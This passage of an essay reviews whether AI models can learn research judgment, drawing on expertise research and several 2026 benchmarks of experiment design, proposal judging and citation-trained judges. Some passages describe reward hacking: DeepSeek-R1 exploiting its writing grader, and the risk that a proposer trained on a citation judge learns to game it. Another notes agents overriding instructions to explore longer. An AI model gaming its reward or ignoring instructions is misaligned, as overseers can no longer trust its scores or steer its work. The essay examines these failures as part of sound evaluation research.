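But a mentor's mistakes are systematic. A student may inherit the mentor's prejudices, and more ratings from the same mentor will not reveal them. The AI researcher Christian Szegedy replied to Olah that most of his research errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticism, and that most of his best work was on ideas everybody had dismissed at first. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since people whose unpopular ideas failed are less likely to offer such advice.

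Developers can copy apprenticeship by having experts grade a machine's proposals, but Silver and Sutton's objection to human prejudgement applies to those grades too.

### Whether human research judgment is as good as it seems

Daniel Kahneman had mostly studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein its successes among firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the expert has had a good opportunity to learn them. Learning them takes long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Experienced nurses on a ward for newborns meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test does. People who pick individual shares don't meet the first condition, because if public information could reliably predict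 a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

Choosing research questions clearly fails the feedback condition. It may also lack valid cues, since a question at the edge of a field has few close precedents. Designing a routine experiment comes much closer to meeting both.

Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review that found real expertise among physicists, mathematicians and astronomers. But they think most expertise is "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at only some of their tasks. A physicist could be excellent at solving problems but poor at judging which ones matter. The physicist might not notice, because people's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

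Kahneman himself tested research judgment in a study with Amos Tversky. They asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would use in various experiments. The experts knew the relevant rules, but they followed their intuitions, which years of research had not corrected, and chose badly.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early-twentieth-century physician who often predicted correctly which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, and so gave them the disease. An eminent scientist who calls a topic promising may similarly make it succeed by attracting students and money to it.

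Luck can also create a reputation for good judgment. Suppose 1,000 researchers have identical judgment, each completes 40 projects, and every project has a 20% chance of success. The average researcher will have eight successes, but about three of the thousand will have 16 or more, and about 28 will have three or fewer. The luckiest group will have at least five times as many successes as the unluckiest, despite having the same judgment. The large gaps between researchers that Erdil cites are therefore weak evidence of differences in skill.

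If human research judgment is weak, machines can match it more easily. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgments with statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, while 65 showed no difference. Formulas have an advantage where cues are weak, partly because they apply them consistently.

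This complicates the feedback explanation. Poor feedback should make machines slow to develop good judgment about research questions, but people had to learn from poor feedback too. Narayanan says of reasoning in general that the same factors may limit both people and machines. Machines could therefore match people early and still be bad at the task. The comparison with formulas is limited, however, because a formula needs a measurable criterion of success and a set of similar cases, and new research questions provide neither.

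### Agency as the missing factor

According to a 2026 argument, the missing factor is agency, a learner's control over its own exploration before feedback arrives. People acquire literary taste and scientific judgment from noisy, partial feedback, so accurate grades cannot be essential. On this view, learners develop their own sense of whether an attempt is going well, and outside grades only need to keep that sense roughly accurate.

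The next step in the argument is that training improves only the abilities the learner uses. A child who carries out somebody else's science project learns only to carry out projects, because the child gets no feedback on choosing one. Language models spend most of their training predicting text they did not choose. Reinforcement learning then lets them choose how to solve a problem, but seldom which problem to solve.

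Advocates of this view cite a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around a chamber while the other rode in a small carriage and saw much the same things. Only the walking kittens learned to guide their movements by sight. The passengers did not put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface. In the 2026 argument, agency also has to begin early because pretraining fixes so much of a model. The experiment is poor support for the claim about starting early, because the passengers behaved normally after about two days of moving freely in the light.

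A model that chose its own questions would still need outcomes to learn whether it had chosen well, and those outcomes would take as long to arrive as before. Passive learning also helps somewhat, since the model in Gong and colleagues' test made better predictions after reading advice drawn from other people's decisions.

The argument is more convincing about originality. A model that learns to predict human decisions will tend to reproduce the prevailing view, but some of the most important research began by rejecting it. Einstein, for example, gave up the assumption that time is the same for everyone.

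Suppose two copies of a model see the outcomes of the same number of projects, but one copy chose its own projects and people assigned the other's. The agency argument also predicts that the copy that chose will become better at choosing projects than the other. The feedback explanation gives no clear reason to expect a difference.

### Predictions for each part of research judgment

The table compares machines with experienced researchers. If research counts simply as a recent skill, machines should master all four parts early. The feedback explanation implies a wide gap between designing experiments and choosing questions. The data-scarcity explanation implies a narrower gap, which should shrink as researchers record more of their decisions, even if outcomes are still slow to arrive.

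| Part of research judgment | Evolutionary: research is recent | Evolutionary: judgment uses old abilities | Data-scarcity | Feedback | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments that return a score | Early | Early | In between: papers describe methods but omit failed attempts | Early | Early: models already choose their own steps |
| Deciding what results mean | Early | Late where it depends on noticing something odd | In between: papers give conclusions but few rejected alternatives | In between: follow-up experiments settle some cases | In between |
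| Dropping a failing project | Early | Late | Late | Late | Late, unless models run whole projects |
| Choosing worthwhile questions | Early | Late | Late | Late | Late, unless models choose their own questions |

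## Designing experiments: the part of research judgment with quick feedback

The feedback explanation predicts that machines will learn early to design experiments that quickly return a score. Two tests from 2026 are relevant. One gave AI agents a score to improve, and the other gave them only a research question.

### How TasteVal works

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, on subjects such as training language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. They keep the problems secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but they published one that they did not use. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on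 the selection, and the score is that model's average error on good text in each language. The German pool holds 1.2 billion tokens and the Zulu pool 12 million. Giving every language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text four or five times, and an experiment can show whether that is worthwhile.

A model could choose good experiments and still fail because it writes bad code, so Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two models. The model under test, the Researcher, described each experiment in words. The other, the Coder, wrote the code, ran it and reported what happened. The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, and it was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. Other models rejected experiment descriptions that left research decisions to the Coder, and sent back Coder reports that contained advice.

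Each attempt could use 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor, within an overall limit of 120 hours. The Researcher received a score after each experiment that produced a solution, but the final result came from separate test data whose scores it never received.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six attempts at each problem. They also recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject, then worked with the same Coder under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. This standard is demanding because it compares a model's average attempt with the best of about three human attempts.

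### The compute multiplier

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs to reach it. Suppose an expert's score rises to 0.7 after 5 hours, 0.8 after 10, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that reaches 1.0 after 20 hours has a multiplier of 40 / 20, or 2. A weaker model uses all 40 hours and finishes at 0.8, which the expert reached after 10, so its multiplier is 10 / 40, or 0.25. The comparison always uses the final score of whichever did worse. For very weak and very strong models, Jaffe and Sherburn first compare the model with another model near its level, then convert the result into expert units.

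The idea of measuring research taste in computing time is slightly older. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) called it a "compute efficiency multiplier", because a model that picks the right experiments learns more from the same computing power.

The table shows some of the results. Its last column compares final scores on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1.

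| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Expert baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
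| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Claude Opus 5.5 typically needed less than half the experts' computing time to reach the same score. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, mostly because the experts' time is expensive. The intervals are wide because there are only eight problems (seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one) and a model's multiplier can vary enormously between problems. Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above the expert baseline.

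The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and has since doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn found this turning point by trying nearly every release date and keeping the one that fitted best. They then checked that data with no real turning point would rarely produce one as sharp.

### Why final scores have not accelerated

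Final scores relative to the expert baseline doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold while the final score rose by only 63%.

Both figures can be right because experiments have diminishing returns. In the example above, the expert's score rises by 0.1 each time the computing time doubles. Suppose the stronger model, which reached 1.0 after 20 hours, finishes at 1.1. Its compute multiplier would be eight times the weaker model's, but its final score would be only 38% higher. Once an expert's score has nearly levelled off, a slightly better method can save a lot of time.

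The acceleration may therefore come partly from the shape of these curves. If final scores improve at a steady pace, the compute multiplier will grow at an increasing rate as models reach the flatter part of the experts' curves. One of Jaffe and Sherburn's checks supports this explanation. When they counted only the first few hours of every attempt, the recent doubling time became longer for the compute multiplier and shorter for the final score. But the margins of error are too wide to settle the question, and eight problems are too few to rule out a real acceleration in final scores.

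The choice of measure affects forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their compute figures into the AI Futures Model, which estimates how quickly AI could automate AI research. Its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes, among other things, that models improve equally quickly at choosing which problems to solve, and the feedback explanation gives a reason to doubt that.

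### Taste or optimisation

An obvious objection to TasteVal is that raising a given score is optimisation, whereas researchers need taste mainly when nobody has supplied a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) objected to tests of this type in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* in August, two months before TasteVal appeared. "Agents can't hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses", they wrote, where hill-climbing means making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. They said the same of deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognising when to start again.

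Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this in their paper. They claim to measure only the experimental part of research taste, and they attribute most of the progress so far to better tuning and adaptation of known methods. To check for originality, they had a model with web access classify 540 of the final submissions. It found many new combinations of published methods and some modified versions of existing ones, but no component that was new to the literature. A search of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts found none either.

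But the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a known method. The problems or the 40-hour limit may have given neither the experts nor the models much reason to invent. The result supports the objection that TasteVal does not test originality, but it is not evidence that models are less original than people.

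Improving a score also takes some judgment, and the models had noticeable weaknesses there. In the best human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied between identical training runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. It also put several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through, cancelling about 3% of the experiments it proposed, compared with 11% for the experts. Models that had caught up at choosing experiments were still behind at interpreting results, a skill they should learn later according to the feedback explanation.

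Models are also improving only gradually at predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave them descriptions of 1,173 experiments, with the results of earlier experiments from the same attempt, and asked them to predict each score. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the current pace, they would close 90% of it around October 2030. Better prediction is therefore unlikely to explain the whole jump in the compute multiplier. Persistence may explain part of it, since Fable 5.1 improved its solution after the thirtieth hour in 43% of its attempts, while GPT-5 did so in 21%.

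### A research question without a score

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question. The Princeton University team includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the critic of Moravec's paradox.

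They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The first was about whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's parameters. The second was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and work for days. For each question, it had six days, a $3,000 budget for model usage, and access to graphics processors and the web. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers.

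The original authors gave the first paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the second 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. Engineering did not cause the low scores, since the agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty rented computers. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

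The agents went wrong after their first results. On the personality question, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. On the alarm question, it tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, using small tests and mostly artificial changes to the data. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no alarm of the kind requested could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

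Kirgis and colleagues identify five causes of failure:

- The agents did not recognise how much evidence a publishable paper needs.
- They responded to flaws in their research design by adding caveats instead of devising better experiments.
- They made small corrections but never abandoned a failing approach and started again.
- They misjudged their resources, leaving more than half of the $3,000 unspent.
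- They gradually forgot instructions, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

The agents did get quick feedback from their own AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds and raised many of the criticisms that the human graders later made. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The reviewer mostly repeated that the paper was not good enough, whereas a score would have shown whether each revision was better than the last. It is also unclear how well the reviewer could tell good papers from bad, because it never saw a good one.

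Cong Lu, a co-creator of the automated research system AI Scientist, thinks the agents had too few guardrails. He told Nature, in *AI isn't ready to research itself*, that a more restrictive program around the model would easily have solved some of the problems. That may be true of page limits and unspent money, but Kirgis and colleagues had already told the agents to explore for longer, and they overrode the instruction. A software fault also made the alarm agent restart 14 times and lose some of its working memory. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and the team acknowledges that some of its core members doubt AI will soon improve itself without human help. The test covered only two questions, so it shows that such failures happen but not how common they are.

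### The same model in both tests

Opus 4.8 took both tests, so the model's age does not explain the contrast between them, though a newer model such as Opus 5.5 might have written better papers. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 finished with almost exactly the experts' score and a compute multiplier of 0.84. It did about as well, at 0.80, when it wrote its own code, so the separate Coder does not explain its success. GPT-5.6 Sol had a multiplier of 0.59 on TasteVal, and it repeated most of the failures when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the alarm question.

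A model can therefore be close to expert level at improving a score and still do poor research without one. The feedback explanation predicts this, but the tests differ in several other ways:

| | TasteVal | Shadow evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Raise a given score | Answer a question in a publishable paper |
| Feedback during the work | A score after most experiments | Written AI reviews of drafts |
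| Human standard | Best expert attempt under the same limits | A paper good enough for a leading conference |
| Final judge | A program | The original authors |
| Main attempts by Opus 4.8 | 48 | 2 |

The human standard may matter as much as the feedback, because the original authors had months to work on their questions and nobody has checked whether an expert could write an acceptable paper in six days. The data-scarcity explanation also fits, since the internet has plenty of code and papers about raising benchmark scores but few records of researchers deciding to abandon a hypothesis.

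*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) shows that newer models also have difficulty when there is no score to follow. It took 20 decisions from the unpublished records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. An agent saw what the laboratory knew at the time and had to choose the next step. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on TasteVal, met 40.5% of the grading criteria, and GPT-6 Astra met 40.8%. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so their difficulty was deciding what mattered. However, the criteria follow what the laboratory actually did, so a good alternative could lose marks.

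### Hiding the score

Researchers could isolate the effect of feedback by giving the same model the same task with and without a visible score. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a small version of this experiment. For four of their problems, they hid the scores, the scoring program and the data used to calculate the visible score. They told the Researcher that a program would grade its work, but not how.

| Model | Multiplier with visible score | Multiplier with hidden score |
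|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Hiding the score roughly halved both multipliers, as the feedback explanation would predict, but neither drop was statistically significant. For Opus 5.0, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about four-fifths to a slight gain. If other problems vary as much as these four, a study would need about twelve problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving.

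Even if the drop is real, it is modest, since a halving equals about three months of progress at the recent pace. To make up for the missing score, the models made their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often built them from public data meant to resemble the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, and scores on those tests often predicted the final score poorly. Building a good substitute for a missing score is part of research judgment, and the newer model seems to have been better at it.

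The human experts worked only with visible scores, so the experiment cannot show whether hiding the score harms machines more than people. A larger version should test experts with and without visible scores. If the experts' performance dropped as much as the models' did, missing scores would not explain why machines lag behind people.

The question about alarms would make a good additional task. A program could grade each alarm by how well it detected real losses of accuracy in hidden data. Opus 4.8 could then attempt the question twice more, once with the grade shown after every experiment and once with it hidden. If it still gave up on all its approaches within hours when it could see the grade, the lack of a score could not be the main reason it failed.

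This would still test only how much a model relies on feedback while it works. The feedback explanation is mainly about how a model learns, so a full test would also vary the training. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same research problems, grading one copy's attempts accurately and the other's with frequent random errors. They would then give both copies new problems and hide the scores. If the accurately graded copy chose better experiments, good feedback in training would have improved its judgment even when no score was available.

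## Choosing research questions and judging proposals: the part with weak feedback

No program can score the worth of a research question, so three tests from 2026 relied instead on experts' opinions or on the papers researchers later published. A model can fail such a test because its judgment is poor or because it disagrees with people who are wrong.

### Predicting which proposal experts prefer

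*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models predict experts' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks that the designers of a safety test had not thought of. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal.

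At first the researchers hardly agreed. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Random guesses would match 50% of the time.

| Preferences compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
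| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but it may have helped researchers recognise when they had good reason to be confident. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where one researcher reported strong confidence after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. That left 92 pairs, including many that compared proposals for different questions. Other researchers' scores agreed with the confident researcher's preference on 77% of them.

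Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, at 60%. Tossing a coin for each of the 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, and all the other models fell within that range. If all 19 had been guessing independently, the best would have reached 60% about half the time, so Fable 5's score alone is weak evidence of skill. But its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which is slightly stronger evidence.

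Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that compared proposals for different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that compared proposals for the same question right, much worse than guessing. The instructions told both the models and the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points. Part of the gap between models and people therefore comes from models consistently applying the wrong standard.

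TASTE measures agreement with researchers, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. Agreement can still be evidence of good judgment. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and two researchers each pick it with probability *q*, independently of each other. They then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Agreement of 77% would then mean that each is right 87% of the time, and even the initial 53% would mean 62%. But if the researchers share a prejudice, they can agree often and both be wrong.

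An experiment could settle about 23% of the disagreements in the discussions, which came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on new problems. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently, which no experiment would resolve. In 17%, one of the researchers had misread the proposal.

The comparison also favours people because they could discuss the proposals and the models could not. Baig and colleagues selected pairs for which people had clear preferences, so the 77% is weak evidence of how well researchers would do on an ordinary pair.

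### Good designs for less valuable questions

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested the choice of research question separately from study design. Their test, SnyderBench, is named after Jim Snyder, a leading political economist and one of Hall's former advisers. They gave summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers to 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. Each model then tried 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics, which produced more than 260 usable proposals.

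Doctoral students in American politics and language models compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Hall and Myers chose students who did not know Snyder's work well. The graders judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about an important question, assuming nobody yet knew the answer.

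GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models often proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which cannot separate the effects of the policy from whatever led the states to adopt it. Models released from January 2026 onward instead proposed natural experiments, in which similar people or places happen to be treated differently. Almost all of these models beat Snyder's published work on design, but the graders still found most of these models' questions substantially less valuable than his.

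The feedback explanation predicts a gap between designing studies and choosing questions much like this one. But it predicts early success only for designs that return a quick score, and no program grades whether a natural experiment is convincing. The data-scarcity explanation may fit better, because textbooks and methods papers describe in detail what makes a design credible, while few researchers write down why they chose one question over another.

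Both comparisons were uneven. Snyder had the advantage on questions, because the papers were highly cited work from a long career, whereas the models had no chance to discard their weaker questions after seeing how other researchers received them. The models had the advantage on design, since a proposal only had to look convincing, while Snyder had to find data and make the study work.

The human graders also showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question may not be a meaningful target in political science, or that people may value a question because a person asked it. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with blind grading, unless the graders could tell which proposals came from models. If the graders' preferences had been random, the models would have won about half the comparisons, so disagreement alone does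 not explain the result. Either the students shared a weak preference for Snyder's questions, or the language models that helped with the grading preferred his questions more strongly.

### Comparing proposals with the next year's papers

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, used researchers' later choices as the standard. They gathered the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models, which predict how an environment will change. AI agents searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The team compared these proposals with 11,566 papers that appeared in the same areas between January and August 2026.

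A language model summarised each paper and proposal under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another compared each paper with the five most similar proposals and marked the headings on which they agreed. Rare agreements counted for more. If a fraction *p* of the papers share a heading with another paper, that heading has the weight:

w = −log₂ p

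Among papers on machine-learning systems, 28% shared a problem with another paper and 4% shared an approach. Rarer matches counted for more, so agreement on a problem scored 1.8 and agreement on an approach scored 4.6.

Zhong and colleagues set a human standard by comparing the 2026 papers with one another in the same way. The agents reached about 18% of that standard on ideas and 26% on the choice of papers to cite. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals brought them only slightly closer.

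Agreement with the research community is a poor measure of judgment here. Eleven reviewers also scored 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing their source. The table compares these ratings with each model's average idea matching across the four areas, in the version of the test where agents could read one another's proposals.

| Source | Idea matching (%) | Reviewers' overall rating (0–100) |
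|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6 | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9 | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3 | 46.9 |
| 2026 papers | 12.3 | 49.5 |

Models that matched the community more often generally received lower ratings (rank correlation −0.94). A vague proposal may match many papers because it contains few specifics. Each model's rating covers only 16 proposals, so the exact order is uncertain, but nothing in the table suggests that a higher matching score reflects better taste.

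Zhong and colleagues have a better argument that the agents' unusual ideas were weak. Reviewers scored proposals with no human counterpart 26 points lower than papers on chance of success, and proposals that matched a paper 15 points lower. But the reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as written by AI, and that suspicion may have lowered the scores. The papers also had the advantage of describing finished research.

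The comparison also favors the human researchers. Those who published in August 2026 could build on results from earlier that year, while the agents' library included nothing after 2025. Most of the six models were small, and none was among the leading models of late 2026.

IdeaTaste and SnyderBench seem to disagree about whether models have more trouble choosing research questions or designing studies. In IdeaTaste, agents came closer to people on which problems to study than on how to study them, whereas in SnyderBench, models were better at designs than at questions. But a design that improves on the one researchers chose would score well on SnyderBench and count as a miss on IdeaTaste. Problems are also easier to match than approaches, even for people.

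### Training a judge on citations

Forecasting models can learn from thousands of questions whose answers are already known. Citations offer similar feedback on research, because they record how researchers received millions of old papers.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, turned this record into 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and a similar date, but one had at least eight more citations than the other. The team trained language models to reason about the titles, abstracts and dates and choose the more cited paper. They rewarded the models only for correct choices, with the method DeepSeek had used for mathematics.

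The test pairs had wider citation gaps. In the main test, one paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. Tong and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first paper would score zero. The table shows the results for a model with 30 billion parameters.

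| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers up to 2024, all fields | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| Biology, absent from the training data | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8 | 88.5 |

The trained model slightly outperformed OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6% on the main test. Training raised the smaller model's score by 11.9 points on papers that appeared after the original model's release, so it had not simply memorised which papers became famous. Training also helped when both papers in a pair shared an author, so a well-known name cannot explain the whole gain.

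The judge learned something about how researchers receive papers, but its results outside the fields it was trained on are modest. The gain in biology was nine pairs out of 160. The conference test was easier than it sounds because it used only papers from the top and bottom tenth of reviewers' ratings.

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over an unlimited future, but they counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the newest had been out for only about seven months. The judge may therefore have learned to recognise work that attracts attention quickly.

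### From judging ideas to proposing them

Recognising a promising paper is easier than thinking of one, so the team also used the judge to train a second model to propose research. This model read a highly cited paper and wrote eight ideas for further work. A smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, compared every idea with each of the other seven. The share of comparisons an idea won became its reward:

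reward = comparisons won / 7

An idea that beat five of the others scored 0.71. Training on 4,000 papers this way required about 112,000 comparisons, all made by the same judge.

GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then voted on whether the trained model's ideas were better than the original model's. The trained model won 81.5% of the time with papers from the same months as the training papers, and 83.0% with later ones. Training also raised the model's average win rate against the three voting models' own ideas from 30.3% to 54.2%.

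Most of this improvement did not depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues used an ordinary language model as the judge, without training it on the citation pairs, the resulting proposer still won 73.0% of comparisons with the original on earlier papers and 70.5% on later ones. Citation training raised those win rates by 8.5 and 12.5 points, respectively.

The voting models also answered the same question as the judge: which of two abstracts would get more citations. Together they had predicted the citations of real papers with 84.4% accuracy, but that accuracy may not carry over to abstracts from a model trained to win such comparisons. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the experiment does not show whether the proposer's research judgment improved.

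One of the ideas illustrates the problem. The original paper examined whether training on checked answers can take a model beyond its existing abilities. The trained proposer suggested a bonus for attempts that differ from the model's usual approaches but still look promising. The hard part is recognising a promising attempt, and the proposer wrote only "maybe a confidence threshold?" in its notes before drafting the title and abstract. An experiment would expose this gap, but a judge that reads only the abstract may miss it.

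### Whether citations reward fashion

Citations are only a proxy for a paper's quality, because they also depend on how many researchers work on its topic. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, add that citations reflect the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and arrive years after somebody had to decide whether the idea was worth pursuing.

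A flawed proxy can still help someone choose among existing ideas. Suppose citations depend equally on an idea's quality and its topic's popularity, which are unrelated. Picking the most citable of eight ideas then improves quality by 1.0 standard deviation on average, compared with 1.4 when picking by quality directly.

Using the proxy as a training reward is riskier, because training changes the ideas. If a model can raise its score more easily by mentioning a popular method than by having a better idea, it will learn to mention popular methods. DeepSeek-R1 learned to exploit the grader of its writing in much the same way. In training, Tong and colleagues reduced the risk by comparing only papers from the same field and period, but topics also go in and out of fashion within a field.

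Defenders can reply that human researchers learn from the same signals, such as citations, acceptances and grants, and that some still develop good judgment. The comparison is partly fair, though it concedes that people chase fashionable topics for the same reason a model would. But researchers also see their own experiments fail, even when the idea was fashionable, while the proposing model received no experimental results. The model also adapted repeatedly to one judge's verdicts, whereas a researcher has to satisfy many reviewers with different prejudices.

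Gong, Li and Zhou used journal prestige instead of citations. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four levels and trained models to predict a paper's level from a short description of its question and theory, without its methods, results or authors. The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing.

In management, the best trained model scored 59.2%. Leading models without this training averaged 31.1%, and a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6%. The trained models learned from 4,479 examples of exactly this task, while the 48 editors and board members had only their general experience. So the result is weak evidence that the model has better judgment than an editor, but it shows that a few thousand finished papers contain a pattern experts do not reliably see.

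The journal's level is also a proxy. It reflects what editors and reviewers accepted, so Silver and Sutton's objection to human prejudgement applies to it too.

### Running the ideas or grading them against criteria

Fashion affects the reward less if the reward depends on the results of carrying out the idea. Judging ideas on paper can be misleading. Zhong and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, models' ideas were at first rated higher than people's, but the gap narrowed once someone had carried out the ideas.

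*Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* takes its labels from experimental results. Its dataset has 11,488 pairs of ideas with the same goal, along with each idea's score on a standard benchmark. A model has to predict which idea did better without running either. A good predictor could filter proposals without running experiments, but a model trained to score well on it could exploit its mistakes, as with a citation judge.

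Testing every idea would remove that weakness, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues have built agents that do this for one problem in AI safety. How practical this is depends on the field. If each test took an hour on one graphics processor, 1,000 processors could run 5.3 million tests, the number of attempts in DeepSeek's mathematics training, in about seven months. A large AI company could afford that, but adding processors would not produce the results of 5.3 million clinical trials.

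Experimental results also provide little feedback on the choice of question. They show which of two methods scored higher on a given goal, but somebody still has to decide whether the goal was worth pursuing. Rewards based on such results are therefore more likely to improve the skill TasteVal measures than the one SnyderBench found lacking.

Written criteria, or rubrics, can cover importance as well as performance. A language model grades each proposal against the rubric, and the grade becomes the reward. In TASTE, showing Fable 5 the researchers' rubric raised its accuracy from 46% to 60%. But the models did not follow the rubric's warning about judging how well a proposal answers its question, so a proposer trained on their grades would probably learn to echo the question.

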